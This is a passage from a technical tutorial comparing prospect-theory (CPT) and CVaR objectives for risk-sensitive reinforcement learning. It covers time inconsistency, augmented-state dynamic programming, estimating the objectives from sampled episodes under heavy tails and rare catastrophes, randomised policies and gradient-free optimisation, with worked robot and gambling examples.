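| Before the trip | 0.170 × 28.5 = 4.8 | 0.111 × 57.5 = 6.4 | Detour |
| At the blockage | 1 × 28.5 = 28.5 | 0.454 × 57.5 = 26.1 | Push through |

The robot plans to take the detour if it meets a blockage, but when it reaches one it pushes through, although nothing about the corridor has changed. Before the trip, pushing through means a 5% chance of damage against a 10% chance of the detour's cost, and the inverse-S curve gives 5% about two thirds of the weight of 10%. At the blockage, the probabilities are 50% and 100%, and the curve gives 50% less than half the weight of certainty. The robot would reverse its plan this way at every blockage, for any initial chance of a blockage up to about 97%.

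Without probability weighting, each option's disvalue before the trip is exactly a tenth of its disvalue at the blockage, so their order can't change. The value function therefore doesn't cause this reversal, although a reference point that moves during the episode could cause others.

Adding another hallway that is never blocked and always costs 7 separates the three agents. Before the trip, entering the corridor and taking the detour if it is blocked has a certainty equivalent of 6.0, while entering and pushing through has a certainty equivalent of 8.3. The committed robot enters the corridor and takes the detour if necessary. The naive robot enters with the same plan but pushes through when the corridor is blocked. The sophisticated robot predicts that it would push through, so it takes the other hallway. Their average costs are 4.5, 5 and 7, respectively, so the sophisticated robot does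 worst on average here, even though it predicts its own behavior correctly.

### Gamblers who stay too long

Economists have studied the consequences of this inconsistency for gamblers. In *A Model of Casino Gambling*, Barberis (2009) gave a CPT gambler up to five chances to accept or refuse a 50:50 bet to win or lose $10. The reference point stayed fixed at the gambler's wealth on arrival. Barberis solved the model for 8,000 combinations of the value function's exponent, the loss multiplier and a single probability-weighting parameter for both gains and losses.

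The naive gambler enters the casino in 1,813 of those cases. In 1,021 of them, the gambler plans to leave soon after losing and keep playing while winning, which limits the losses and leaves a small chance of a large gain. In all 1,021, the gambler does roughly the opposite, playing on after losses and leaving with a modest win. With a weighting parameter of 0.65, the gambler gives the 1 in 32 chance of five straight wins about three times its true weight. After four wins, the gambler gives the one-half chance of a fifth a weight of only 0.44, so the same prize no longer justifies the bet.

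With parameters close to the 1992 estimates, the naive gambler refuses a casino with five rounds but enters one that offers at least 26. The sophisticated gambler who can't commit enters in only 753 of the 8,000 cases, all of them far from the 1992 estimates. When Barberis lowers the chance of winning each bet to 46%, the naive gambler usually stays longer than the committed one, and so loses more on average.

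Some gamblers keep to their plan by leaving their bank card at home. A designer could similarly remove the robot's ability to push through a blockage. But a designer who already knows which action to remove has little need for CPT to choose it.

Ebert and Strack (2015), in *Until the Bitter End*, reached a more extreme result. They considered a naive CPT agent that can stop gambling at any moment, with no final round, and proved that it never stops, even if the game loses money on average. Their proof relies on a strategy that we can imitate with fair coin tosses for 1 unit each. The agent resolves to stop when it is 1 down or 99 up. A fair game reaches 99 first with a probability of 1%, so with the 1992 parameters the resolution has a CPT value of

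$$0.0553 \times 99^{0.88} - 0.945 \times 2.25 = 1.03.$$

This plan is better than not playing. In 99% of cases the agent is soon 1 down, the point at which it planned to stop. Stopping there has a value of −2.25, but a new plan to stop at 2 down or 98 up has a value of −0.79, so the agent plays on. The same comparison favours another round at every later loss. An agent with limited funds therefore plays an unfavourable game until it is bankrupt.

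The theorem requires probability weighting to be strong relative to loss aversion, and Ebert and Strack report that the usual parameter estimates meet this condition. It also requires enough small bets for the agent to combine into long shots. Barberis's naive gambler can still leave after a win because he has only five even bets, which are too few.

Ebert and Strack call such predictions unrealistic and treat them as a problem for CPT as a description of people. But a program that uses CPT as its objective could still behave as predicted. Habit, fatigue or family can make a person stop gambling, whereas a program that re-plans to maximise its CPT value is guided only by that value.

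Henderson, Hobson and Tse (2017), in *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context*, replied that the result depends on excluding randomised plans. If the agent may randomise, it can stop voluntarily. In one example from *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021), the best plan includes a 20% chance of leaving before the first bet, so an agent following a plan of this kind may well leave. This weakens the claim that a naive CPT agent never stops, but a safety engineer would want more assurance than a chance that the agent will stop.

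Making the agent sophisticated, meaning aware that it will later want to depart from its plan, creates the opposite problem. *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles* (2026) models such an agent with equilibrium strategies, in which each decision is consistent with the agent's later ones. According to *Never, Ever Getting Started*, a sophisticated CPT agent that can't commit to a plan never gambles or invests under the empirically relevant versions of the theory, however high the expected gain. A robot built this way might turn down useful work because it would predict that it wouldn't stop as planned.

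### CVaR reverses too

CVaR is coherent, but coherence concerns a single evaluation and doesn't make an agent consistent over time. Suppose now that the corridor is blocked on 1% of trips and that pushing through fails 40% of the time. At a tail fraction of 5%, the two plans have the following CVaR before the trip:

$$\text{push through: } \frac{0.01 \times 0.4 \times 100}{0.05} = 8, \qquad \text{detour: } \frac{0.01 \times 45}{0.05} = 9.$$

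The robot plans to push through the blockage. If it applies CVaR at 5% again when it gets there, it takes the detour instead, because the detour costs 45 and the worst 5% of attempts to push through all cost 100.

Before the trip, every blocked episode falls in the worst 5%, so the plan depends only on the average cost of a blockage, which is 40 for pushing through. At the blockage, the robot no longer counts the 99% of trips that went well and considers only the worst 5% of the remaining outcomes. Unlike CPT's reversal, which made the robot bolder than its plan, this one makes it more careful and raises the average cost of a blockage by 5 units.

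A naive CVaR agent can also become less careful than it planned to be. Suppose 4% of a robot's trips begin with an unavoidable fault that costs 100. On all other trips, the robot can accept a certain cost of 50 or take a gamble with a 4% chance of costing 60. Faults make up four fifths of the worst 5% of trips. If the robot gambles, trips that cost 60 make up the rest, and the CVaR is 92, compared with 90 if it accepts the certain cost. The robot therefore plans to accept the certain cost. Once it learns that its trip has no fault, however, the gamble's CVaR is only 48, so it gambles.

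Keeping to a plan is desirable only to the extent that the criterion used to choose it is good. Most of us would prefer the robot that broke its plan here, since accepting a certain loss of 50 to avoid a 4% chance of losing 60 is absurd.

A ceiling can also rule out every option partway through a trip. Before the trip, both plans for the rarely blocked corridor meet a ceiling of 10 on CVaR at 5%, with values of 8 and 9. At the blockage, the values are 100 and 45, so a robot that applies the same ceiling again has no permitted action. A ceiling of 10 on average cost would have the same problem, because the averages at the blockage are 40 and 45. The designer has to decide in advance whether a limit applies to all episodes taken together or to every situation an episode may reach.

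### Remembering the cost so far

The usual cure for CVaR starts from the formula with the reserve $t$. Once $t$ is fixed, the agent has an ordinary expected-cost problem, in which it pays the overrun $(C-t)^+$ once, at the end of the episode. It only needs to know how much cost it has already incurred. Adding that number $z$ to the environment's state gives an augmented state, for which a Bellman equation exists:

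$$V_H(s,z) = (z-t)^+, \qquad V_h(s,z) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s',\, z+c_h)\big].$$

The algorithm works backwards from the last step $H$, then chooses the value of $t$ that gives the lowest $t + V_0/\alpha$. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published this kind of solution in 2011.

In the corridor that is blocked on 1% of trips, the best reserve is 0. At the blockage the robot compares average overruns of 40 for pushing through and 45 for the detour, so it pushes through as planned. It stays consistent only because it keeps the original reserve. If it chose a new reserve at the blockage, it would again compare 100 with 45 and take the detour.

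The running record can change what the robot does at the same blockage. Suppose other hazards had led to a best reserve of 60. A robot that arrives with no costs takes the detour, because the detour causes no overrun, whereas pushing through would overrun by 40 on 40% of attempts. If the robot has already used up the 60, every further unit counts as overrun, so it pushes through, at an expected cost of 40 compared with 45 for the detour.

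This behaviour is similar to, but milder than, that of the CPT agent that gambles after falling behind its target. Once the reserve is gone, the CVaR agent minimises average cost, so it never accepts a gamble that is worse on average than a sure cost. The behaviour also shows that CVaR's translation invariance prevents an earlier loss from changing the agent's choices only if the agent re-plans from scratch. An agent that follows its original CVaR plan may take the loss into account.

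The method requires more computation than solving an ordinary problem, because past costs can take any value in a continuous range and the algorithm must solve the problem again for each candidate $t$. For a fixed policy, the objective is convex in $t$, but its minimum over policies need not be, so a search that stops at the first local minimum may miss a lower one.

### A tail fraction that changes on the way

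In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed adding a different number to the state, the current tail fraction. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a grid can cover it more easily than an open-ended total of costs. The proposal rests on a decomposition of CVaR over the next state $s'$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\,\xi(s')}(C \mid s').$$

Here $\xi(s')$ is the factor, at most $1/\alpha$, by which the opponent from the dual representation multiplies the probability of $s'$. When the opponent raises a state's probability, the tail fraction in that state rises too. In the rarely blocked corridor, the opponent multiplies the chance of a blockage by 20. The tail fraction after a blockage rises from 5% to 100%, which makes CVaR equal to the average, and the total is 0.01 × 20 × 40 = 8. A robot that tracks the tail fraction therefore compares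 its options at a blockage by their averages, which is the right reason to push through.

Many later algorithms built on the proposal. But Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when an algorithm uses it to find the best policy, no matter how fine the grid is.

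Their counterexample uses returns, so higher is better, and a tail fraction of 50%. An episode starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B always returns 10. In state A the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 40% and 100 otherwise. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half of episodes return 0 and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, which gives a CVaR of −14. The best attainable CVaR is 0.

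The algorithm reports a CVaR of 4. In the true problem, the agent fixes its policy and the opponent then chooses the least favourable probabilities. The algorithm reverses that order, so the agent picks its action in state A after seeing how much probability the opponent has put there. The gamble is better if that probability is above 60%, and the sure 0 is better if it is below. An agent that could respond this way would never do worse than 4, but an actual policy has to settle on one action. The two actions tie at exactly 60%, so an algorithm could return the gamble and report a CVaR of 4 for a policy whose CVaR is −14.

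Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, looked for the cause in how such an algorithm evaluates the policies it returns. They proved that the reported value is never lower than the policy's true CVaR of return, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also constructed an environment in which no single policy on this augmented state is optimal for every initial tail fraction. They advise training a policy for one chosen level of risk, as the method with the reserve $t$ does.

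Hau and colleagues note that the correction does not affect that older method. They also found that a similar decomposition works for finding the policy with the best quantile, but that a decomposition proposed for EVaR gives wrong values even for a fixed policy.

### Why the same record does not solve CPT

A CPT agent can use the augmented state too. Lepel and Barakat prove that for any policy that depends on the whole history, there is one that depends only on the current state, the time and the reward so far, and gives the same distribution of returns. CPT and CVaR both depend only on that distribution, so an agent optimizing either one doesn't need to remember anything else about the history.

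Even when we know what a policy must remember, we may not be able to compute it step by step. CPT weights cumulative probabilities, so an outcome's weight depends on the whole episode, including branches the agent can no longer reach. At the blockage, the robot can't work out the planned weight of a cost of 100 from its position and costs so far, because the weight also depends on how often the corridor is blocked. CVaR has the same dependence, but the single number $t$ summarises it. CPT's smooth curves have no such summary, and a backward recursion would need to know the distribution of returns it is trying to find.

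Without probability weighting, the objective is the average of a function of the final return. It then has a Bellman equation on the state augmented with a record of past rewards, even with loss aversion and a curved value function. If the value function is exponential, the agent doesn't need this record. Lepel and Barakat show that adding probability weighting can make the record necessary even with an exponential value function.

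A designer can still search for the best CPT policy by other means and then freeze it, which produces a committed agent. In the corridor that is blocked on 10% of trips, this agent takes the detour as planned. Later changes to the system can break this commitment. For example, if an engineer adds a planner that re-evaluates the CPT value during the trip, the robot would push through, although each component still maximises the approved objective.

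### Applying the criterion at every step

A nested objective removes the inconsistency by definition. The agent starts at the last step and works backwards, and at each step applies the criterion to the immediate cost plus the value of the next state:

$$V_h(s) = \min_a \rho\big(c_h + V_{h+1}(s')\big).$$

The agent already accounts for its later choices when it plans, so it has no reason to depart from them, but it no longer minimizes static CVaR. In the corridor that is blocked on 1% of trips, an agent using nested CVaR at 5% takes the detour at the blockage, at a cost of 45, and assigns the whole trip a value of 9. It therefore gives up the plan with a static CVaR of 8.

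Nesting can greatly exaggerate small risks. Suppose a crash costs 100 and happens only if three safeguards fail in sequence, each with a probability of 5%. The crash happens in 1 in 8,000 episodes, and its static CVaR at 5% is 0.25. Nested CVaR averages only over the worst 5% of outcomes at each step, where the safeguard always fails, so its value is 100, as if the crash were certain. If the simulator revealed all three results in a single step, the nested value would also be 0.25. The objective therefore depends on how the programmer divides the episode into steps.

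It would be natural to assume that nested CVaR is at least always the stricter of the two. It isn't. Suppose a trip goes wrong early with probability 4%, at a sure cost of 50, and otherwise has a 1% chance of a cost of 100 later. The worst 5% of episodes cost 59.2 on average. In the nested calculation the later danger has a CVaR of 20, and combining it with the early fault gives

$$\frac{0.04 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 20}{0.05} = 44.$$

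This policy meets a ceiling of 50 on the nested value but not on the static value. An engineer can't use the nested value to determine how the policy does in the worst 5% of episodes.

Nested CPT is also consistent, but it still favours the reckless choice in the corridor that is blocked on 10% of trips. If each step passes back a certainty equivalent, the robot pushes through the blockage, where the certainty equivalent is a cost of 40.8. The certainty equivalent for the whole trip is then 5.4. Static CPT, applied before the trip, gives the same behaviour a certainty equivalent of 8.3, so nesting also rates the plan as less costly than static CPT does.

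Published versions of nested CPT can differ from this. The update in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* first takes the ordinary average of the next states' values, then applies CPT to the immediate cost plus that average. The weighting curve therefore applies to the probability of damage if damage is a random immediate cost. But if the robot moves at random into a damaged state and incurs the cost there, the curve isn't applied to that probability, so a rare catastrophe gets no extra weight.

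The paper also claims that repeating its update always brings the estimates closer together under certain conditions on the utility functions, but those conditions appear to be incomplete. With a linear loss function of slope 2.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, one update on a sure loss multiplies the difference between two estimates by about 2 (2.25 × 0.9) instead of shrinking it. Passing back certainty equivalents would avoid this particular problem, because a sure cost would then keep its own value.

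## Estimating the two values from sampled episodes

The examples so far used known probabilities, but a designer usually has only $n$ independent episodes and has to estimate the CPT value or the CVaR from them.

### Sorting the returns for CPT

Prashanth and colleagues treat each recorded episode as an outcome with probability $1/n$ and apply the CPT formula to the record. Sort the returns from the worst, $R_{(1)}$, to the best, $R_{(n)}$. The decision weight of the $i$-th return is then

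$$\hat\pi_i = \begin{cases} w^-\big(\tfrac{i}{n}\big) - w^-\big(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\big) & \text{if } R_{(i)} < x_0 \\[4pt] w^+\big(\tfrac{n-i+1}{n}\big) - w^+\big(\tfrac{n-i}{n}\big) & \text{if } R_{(i)} \ge x_0 \end{cases}$$

and the estimate is $\sum_i \hat\pi_i\, v(R_{(i)} - x_0)$. Here is the calculation for five episodes, with the 1992 parameters and the reference point at zero.

| Return | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
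|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.257 | −129.5 | −33.3 |
| −20 | 0.135 | −31.4 | −4.2 |
| 0 | 0.104 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.109 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.261 | 31.3 | 8.2 |

The estimated CPT value is −28.5, the same as that of a sure loss of 17.9. The average return is −12.

Prashanth and colleagues' printed algorithm has an error in the sum for gains. It gives the best episode's weight to the second-best episode and omits the best one, which would lower this estimate to −35.5. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) has the correct sum. The error has little effect with thousands of episodes, but it could mislead someone checking an implementation on a small sample.

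### Averaging the worst costs

The CVaR estimate is the average of the worst $\alpha n$ costs. The same five episodes have costs of 100, 20, 0, −10 and −50. At a tail fraction of 40%, the estimate is the average of 100 and 20, which is 60. At 50%, the tail contains two and a half episodes, and the estimate is (100 + 20 + 0.5 × 0)/2.5 = 48. The formula with the reserve $t$ gives the same estimates if we replace its expectation with the sample average.

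When $\alpha n$ is 1 or less, the estimate is the highest cost in the sample. Suppose a policy costs 100 in 5% of episodes and nothing otherwise, so its CVaR at 5% is 100. A sample of 20 episodes has a 36% chance of containing no costly episode. The estimate is 0 in that case and 100 otherwise, so it averages 64. In general, small samples tend to underestimate CVaR and make a policy look safer than it is, because the estimate is the minimum over $t$ of a sample average, and the average of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the averages.

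### How many episodes each estimate needs

Estimating an average to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so halving the error takes four times as many. Prashanth and colleagues prove that the same order of episodes is enough to estimate the CPT value if the values of outcomes are bounded and the weighting curves are Lipschitz, meaning that their slopes are bounded.

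The curves fitted to human choices are not Lipschitz, because they are infinitely steep at a probability of zero. The 1992 curves meet only the weaker Hölder condition,

$$|w(p) - w(q)| \le H\,|p - q|^h,$$

with an exponent $h$ of 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. The guarantee then requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{2/h}$ episodes. For an error of 0.01, measured against a largest value of 1, the loss curve needs about 63 times as many episodes as a Lipschitz curve, leaving constants aside. If the returns include gains, the exponent for the whole calculation is 0.61 and the multiple is about 360. Prelec's curve is steeper still near zero and meets the Hölder condition for no exponent at all, so this guarantee does not cover it.

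For CVaR, Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, give a bound with explicit constants. Let every cost lie between 0 and 1, and let $\hat C$ be the estimated CVaR of one fixed policy. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the true CVaR is at most

$$\hat C + \sqrt{\frac{27\,\hat C\,K}{5\,\alpha n}} + 2\epsilon_n \hat C + \frac{27\,K}{5\,\alpha n}, \qquad K = \ln\frac{\lceil \log_2 (n/\alpha) \rceil}{\delta},$$

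where $\epsilon_n = \sqrt{K/(2\alpha n)} + K/(3\alpha n)$. Apart from the slowly growing $K$, the sample size and the tail fraction enter only through $\alpha n$, the number of episodes in the tail. Cutting the tail fraction from 5% to 0.5% therefore takes about ten times as many episodes for the same accuracy. The bound also tightens when the estimated CVaR is small.

The constants are so large that with 10,000 episodes, a tail fraction of 5% and an estimate of 0.1, the 95% upper limit is 0.27. At a tail fraction of 0.5%, the limit is above 1, the highest possible cost, so it is useless. If the designer picks the policy after seeing the data, $K$ gains a term that grows with how far the choice is from one fixed in advance.

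The next table compares the guarantees for an error of 0.01, again without constants and for a CVaR that isn't small.

| Criterion | Order of the sample size | Multiple of the number for the average |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 |
| CVaR at 5% | $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ | 20 |
| CVaR at 1% | $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |
| CPT, losses only | $1/\varepsilon^{2/0.69}$ | 63 |
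| CPT, gains and losses | $1/\varepsilon^{2/0.61}$ | 360 |

As the required error shrinks, CVaR's multiple stays the same while CPT's grows, reaching about 500 for losses only at an error of 0.001.

### The price of a steep curve

Prashanth and Bhat treat CVaR, spectral measures and CPT with one method based on the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a sample doesn't include a one-in-a-million cost of 1,000,000, its distribution is a distance of 1 from the true one.

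They show that CVaR changes by at most the distance divided by $\alpha$. In this example, with a tail fraction of 5%, the limit is 20, and CVaR changes by exactly that much. A spectral measure changes by at most the distance times the largest weight in its spectrum. For CPT, the limit involves the distance raised to the power $h$, so a small distance can produce a proportionally much larger change. Known results on how fast a sample approaches the true distribution then give an error bound for all three. For CVaR, the number of episodes this bound requires grows as $1/\alpha^2$. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that this dependence on the tail fraction is not the best possible for bounded costs.

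The CPT guarantee requires a larger sample because the weighting curve has infinite slope at zero, which also lets it overweight rare events without limit. Coherent measures can also have this infinite slope. For example, the proportional hazards transform with $r = 0.69$ is coherent but has the same exponent as CPT's loss curve, so it has the same guarantee. Prashanth and Bhat's result for spectral measures excludes this transform because its spectrum is unbounded, but their result for CPT covers it because the transform is a form of rank-dependent expected utility, which is a special case of CPT.

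But the multiple of 63 is probably far too pessimistic for the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted. The guarantee allows for an equally large error in the observed frequency at every probability, whereas the frequency of a rare event has a typical error of only $\sqrt{p/n}$. Multiplying this by the slope of the loss curve near zero gives

$$0.69\,p^{-0.31} \times \sqrt{p/n} = 0.69\,p^{0.19}/\sqrt{n},$$

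which shrinks as the event becomes rarer. With 10,000 episodes, a typical error in the frequency changes the weight of a 50% chance by 0.0031 and that of a 0.1% chance by only 0.0017. For outcomes within fixed limits, the typical error of a CPT estimate should therefore still fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The steep slope raises the order of the sample size only when the exponent is below one half, as in a proportional hazards transform with $r = 0.4$.

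All these errors are relative to the largest possible value, so a small one gives a safety engineer little reassurance. If a catastrophe has a loss of 1,000,000, an error of 0.01 on this scale is an error of 10,000.

### Heavy tails

Wang's example showed that a steep weighting curve can make the measured risk infinite even when the average cost is finite. Suppose the chance of a cost above $z$ falls as $z^{-k}$. The average and the CVaR are finite if $k$ is above 1, but with the 1992 parameters the CPT value of the losses is finite only if $k$ is above 0.88/0.69, or about 1.28. For gains the threshold is 1.44. If gains and losses each have a $k$ below their threshold, the CPT value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. An engineer would not notice an infinite or undefined value from the data, since every sample gives a finite estimate. The estimate would tend to move further from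 zero as the sample grew.

Heavy tails also make CVaR hard to estimate. In Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, the only condition on the costs is that the average of $C^{1+\lambda}$ is finite for some $\lambda$ up to 1. The error is then of the order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, halving the error multiplies the number of episodes needed by eight instead of four. There is also a proof that no method of choosing the option with the lowest CVaR can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. Even when one option is clearly the best, a single observation can change which option has the lowest estimated CVaR. The chance of this is small but falls slowly as the sample size grows.

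A common remedy is to limit the influence of extreme observations. Mulumudi and colleagues and Prashanth and Bhat both do this with a cut-off that rises with the sample size. Prashanth and Bhat's formula for the truncated distribution moves an extreme return to the cut-off, but their accompanying description replaces it with 0, which would remove catastrophic returns from the estimate. They also give no bound for CPT when tails are heavy. Their CPT result for lighter tails assumes a value function whose slope stays between two positive limits, which the standard power function violates at the reference point.

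### Catastrophes missing from the sample

Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 1,000,000 and otherwise costs nothing. The chance that 10,000 episodes contain no catastrophe is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} = 99.0\%.$$

The table shows what the two estimates would be.

| Catastrophes in 10,000 episodes | Chance | Estimated CVaR at 5% | Estimated CPT certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
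| None | 99.0% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.99% | 2,000 | 730 |
| True value | | 20 | 19.7 |

In 99 tests out of 100, the dangerous outcome never occurs, so neither estimate reflects the danger, even under CPT, whose probability weighting cannot increase an observed frequency of zero. In the remaining test, both estimates greatly overstate the danger.

Averaged over many such tests, the CVaR estimate is correct, because it equals 20 times the average cost as long as fewer than 5% of the episodes have a cost. The CPT estimate is too low on average, because it weights the catastrophe at about 17 times its true probability, while the exact calculation gives 72 times. Sampling therefore removes most of the extra weight that was supposed to make CPT attractive for rare disasters.

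A designer needs about 3 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing this catastrophe at least once. With fewer, the designer can report an upper limit instead of an estimate. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives such a limit for CVaR if the designer knows a maximum for the cost. This condition is unavoidable because episodes without a catastrophe don't show how bad an unseen outcome could be. After 10,000 such episodes, the probability of a catastrophe could still plausibly be 0.03%. If the highest possible cost is 1,000,000, the CVaR at 5% could be about 6,000. Mhammedi and colleagues' more general bound gives 71,000 for the same episodes. The 2026 paper also covers samples from a substitute for the true distribution, such as a simulator that needs less computation, if the designer can bound the difference between the two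 distributions.

### Making rare failures appear

Importance sampling changes the simulator so that failures happen more often, then corrects for the change. If the designer raises the chance of the catastrophe from one in a million to 1%, 10,000 episodes will contain about 100 catastrophes. Each one counts as 1/10,000 of an episode, the ratio of its true probability to its probability in the altered simulator. The estimated CVaR is typically within about 2 of the true 20. The same correction works for CPT if the designer adds up the corrected weights before applying the weighting curve. The estimated certainty equivalent is typically within about 1.5 of the true 19.7.

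The method requires a simulator that the designer can alter and some idea of which events lead to failure. A poorly chosen change can make the estimate worse, because a few episodes with very large corrections may dominate it. Prashanth and Fu wrote in 2022 that CVaR needs such a technique, but that no reinforcement learning algorithm had yet combined one with a proof of convergence. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) presents an algorithm that adapts its sampling distribution during optimisation. The distribution favours the tail and is similar to the opponent's distribution in CVaR's dual representation.

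Another option is to restart the simulator in the states where failures begin. Complete episodes rarely reach those states, so most of their samples come from other states. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) run a small pilot test that samples every state-action pair equally. They use the results to calculate how much the uncertainty about each pair affects the CVaR estimate, and allocate the remaining samples in proportion to that effect. They then compute the final estimate backwards from the end of the episode, using the transition probabilities learned from the new samples.

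They tested this on a slippery version of CliffWalking, a standard grid task beside a cliff, with a tail fraction of 10%. For the same number of simulated steps, the mean squared error was 76% lower than with complete episodes, and 41% lower than when they sampled pairs in proportion to how often the policy visits them. The method needed only 32% to 45% as many steps as sampling complete episodes to reach the same accuracy.

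The method's weak point is the pilot test, which can also miss the rare outcome. The method then takes too few samples from the pair that causes that outcome. In tests with language models that repeatedly reviewed their own answers, the method did worse than an even split of the budget for two of six models. Bourigault and colleagues therefore also propose a version that averages the method's allocation with one based on visits. In the same tests, this version's error was less than a tenth of the even split's for all six models.

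They also prove that when failures are rarer than the tail fraction, CVaR is a rescaled average, so the same allocation is best for estimating both. In tests on financial problems with failures this rare, an allocation based partly on the average did better than their tail-based version in 15 of 16 settings. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe, estimating CVaR at 5% is therefore exactly as hard as estimating the average cost, because the value and its error are both multiplied by 20.

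When a designer can't make failures more frequent, they can compensate for the missing data by assuming a shape for the tail. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *Concentration of risk measures*, note that if costs follow an exponential distribution, the average cost determines the CVaR. The CVaR is then $1 + \ln(1/\alpha)$ times the average, or about 4 times at 5% and 7.9 times at 0.1%. Extreme value theory, which Gao and colleagues used for their quantile limit, requires an assumption only about the highest costs. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use it to train neural networks that hedge financial positions. Their policies behaved much like policies trained on the ordinary CVaR estimate under normal conditions, but lost less in extreme scenarios at every training sample size tested.

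Such a fit extrapolates from the high costs already on record. This is reasonable for market losses, where a crash is a larger version of an ordinary fall. It is much less reasonable for a delivery robot whose record contains only scrapes and jams, because the size of those costs does not indicate how often the robot might knock someone down a staircase.

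## Optimising a policy for each objective

So far the policy was fixed, and the only task was to estimate its CPT value or CVaR. Training has to search for the best policy. The two criteria differ in how hard this search is and in the kind of policy it finds.

### When tossing a coin beats both options

Suppose the detour around the blocked corridor costs 40 instead of 45, with the reference point still at zero cost. A CPT robot that must pick one route takes the detour, because pushing through has a certainty equivalent of 40.8. But if it pushes through on a randomly chosen quarter of blocked trips, the policy's certainty equivalent is 39.4, which is better than either route alone.

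The coin toss lowers the probability of a cost of at least 40 from 100% to 87.5%, which the fitted curve weights as only 74.5%. This reduction is larger than the penalty for the new 12.5% chance of damage, even though the curve weights that chance as 19.4%. The robot therefore tosses the coin and damages something on one blocked trip in eight. Its average cost rises from 40 to 42.5, but its objective rewards it for making a sure cost uncertain.

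Lepel and Barakat prove that CPT can require randomisation with an example about gains. Action A always returns 1, while action B returns 1.5 or 0 with equal probability. Outcomes count at face value, and the weighting curve has a slope of 5 up to a probability of 10% and a slope of 5/9 above it. If the agent picks B with probability $p$, the CPT value is

$$w^+\!\left(1 - \tfrac{p}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^+\!\left(\tfrac{p}{2}\right).$$

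The CPT objective is 1 if the agent always picks A and 1.08 if it always picks B, but 1.19 if it picks B 20% of the time. At that rate, the top return has a probability of exactly 10%, which is where the steep part of the probability weighting curve ends. The mixture scores higher than either pure policy only because of this weighting. Without it, the objective would be an average, and a mixture of two policies can't have a higher average than the better of the two.

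In 100 training runs on this problem at each of several batch sizes, the agent got closer to the right mixture as the batches grew, with an error roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the batch size. With small batches, it chose the gamble more often than was optimal under the objective.

An agent that only minimises CVaR never needs to randomise if its state includes the cost so far. Fixing the reserve $t$ at its best value leaves an ordinary expected-cost problem, which always has a deterministic solution.

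A ceiling on CVaR can make randomisation useful again. Take the earlier delivery example, with the cost of the detour back at 45 and a ceiling of 60 on the CVaR at a tail fraction of 80%. A deterministic robot must take the detour and earn 6 instead of the corridor's 10. A robot that pushes through the corridor 60% of the time and otherwise takes the detour has a CVaR of exactly 60 and earns 8.4 on average. A ceiling of 47 on the average cost would also lead to a mixture, so this effect isn't specific to CVaR. A designer who doesn't want a randomised policy can require a deterministic one and accept the lower reward.

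### Learning from two noisy CPT values

Prashanth and colleagues search for a good CPT policy without using any knowledge of how the policy produces its returns. Let $\theta$ be the list of the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. At each update, the algorithm draws a random sign $\Delta_i$, either +1 or −1, for every parameter. It runs one batch of episodes with all the parameters shifted by $\delta\Delta$ and another with all of them shifted the opposite way, and estimates the CPT value of each batch. The estimated slope for parameter $i$ is

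$$\hat g_i = \frac{\hat V(\theta + \delta\Delta) - \hat V(\theta - \delta\Delta)}{2\,\delta\,\Delta_i}.$$

If the shift $\delta$ is 0.1 and the two estimates are −27 and −29, the slope is +10 for every parameter that went up in the better batch and −10 for every one that went down. The algorithm then moves every parameter a small step in the direction of its estimated slope.

Two batches are enough for any number of parameters, but dividing by $2\delta$ magnifies errors. In this example, an error of 1 in the difference between the two values changes every slope by 5. The shift $\delta$ has to shrink during training, so the batches have to grow. If $\delta$ shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$ over $n$ updates and the batch size grows as $n^{\nu}$, convergence requires $\nu h/2 > \gamma$, where $h$ is the Hölder exponent of the weighting curves. The paper states its general condition correctly but prints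 this inequality the wrong way round. With $\gamma = 0.101$, as in the paper's experiments, and $h = 0.61$ for gains, batches must grow about a hundredfold over a million updates.

Having many parameters causes a worse problem, because they all move at once and each estimated slope also includes the slopes of all the others, added with random signs. If 10,000 parameters have equal slopes, the noise in each estimate is typically 100 times the slope itself, even if both CPT values are exact. A neural network with millions of parameters would learn very slowly this way.

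### The CPT policy gradient

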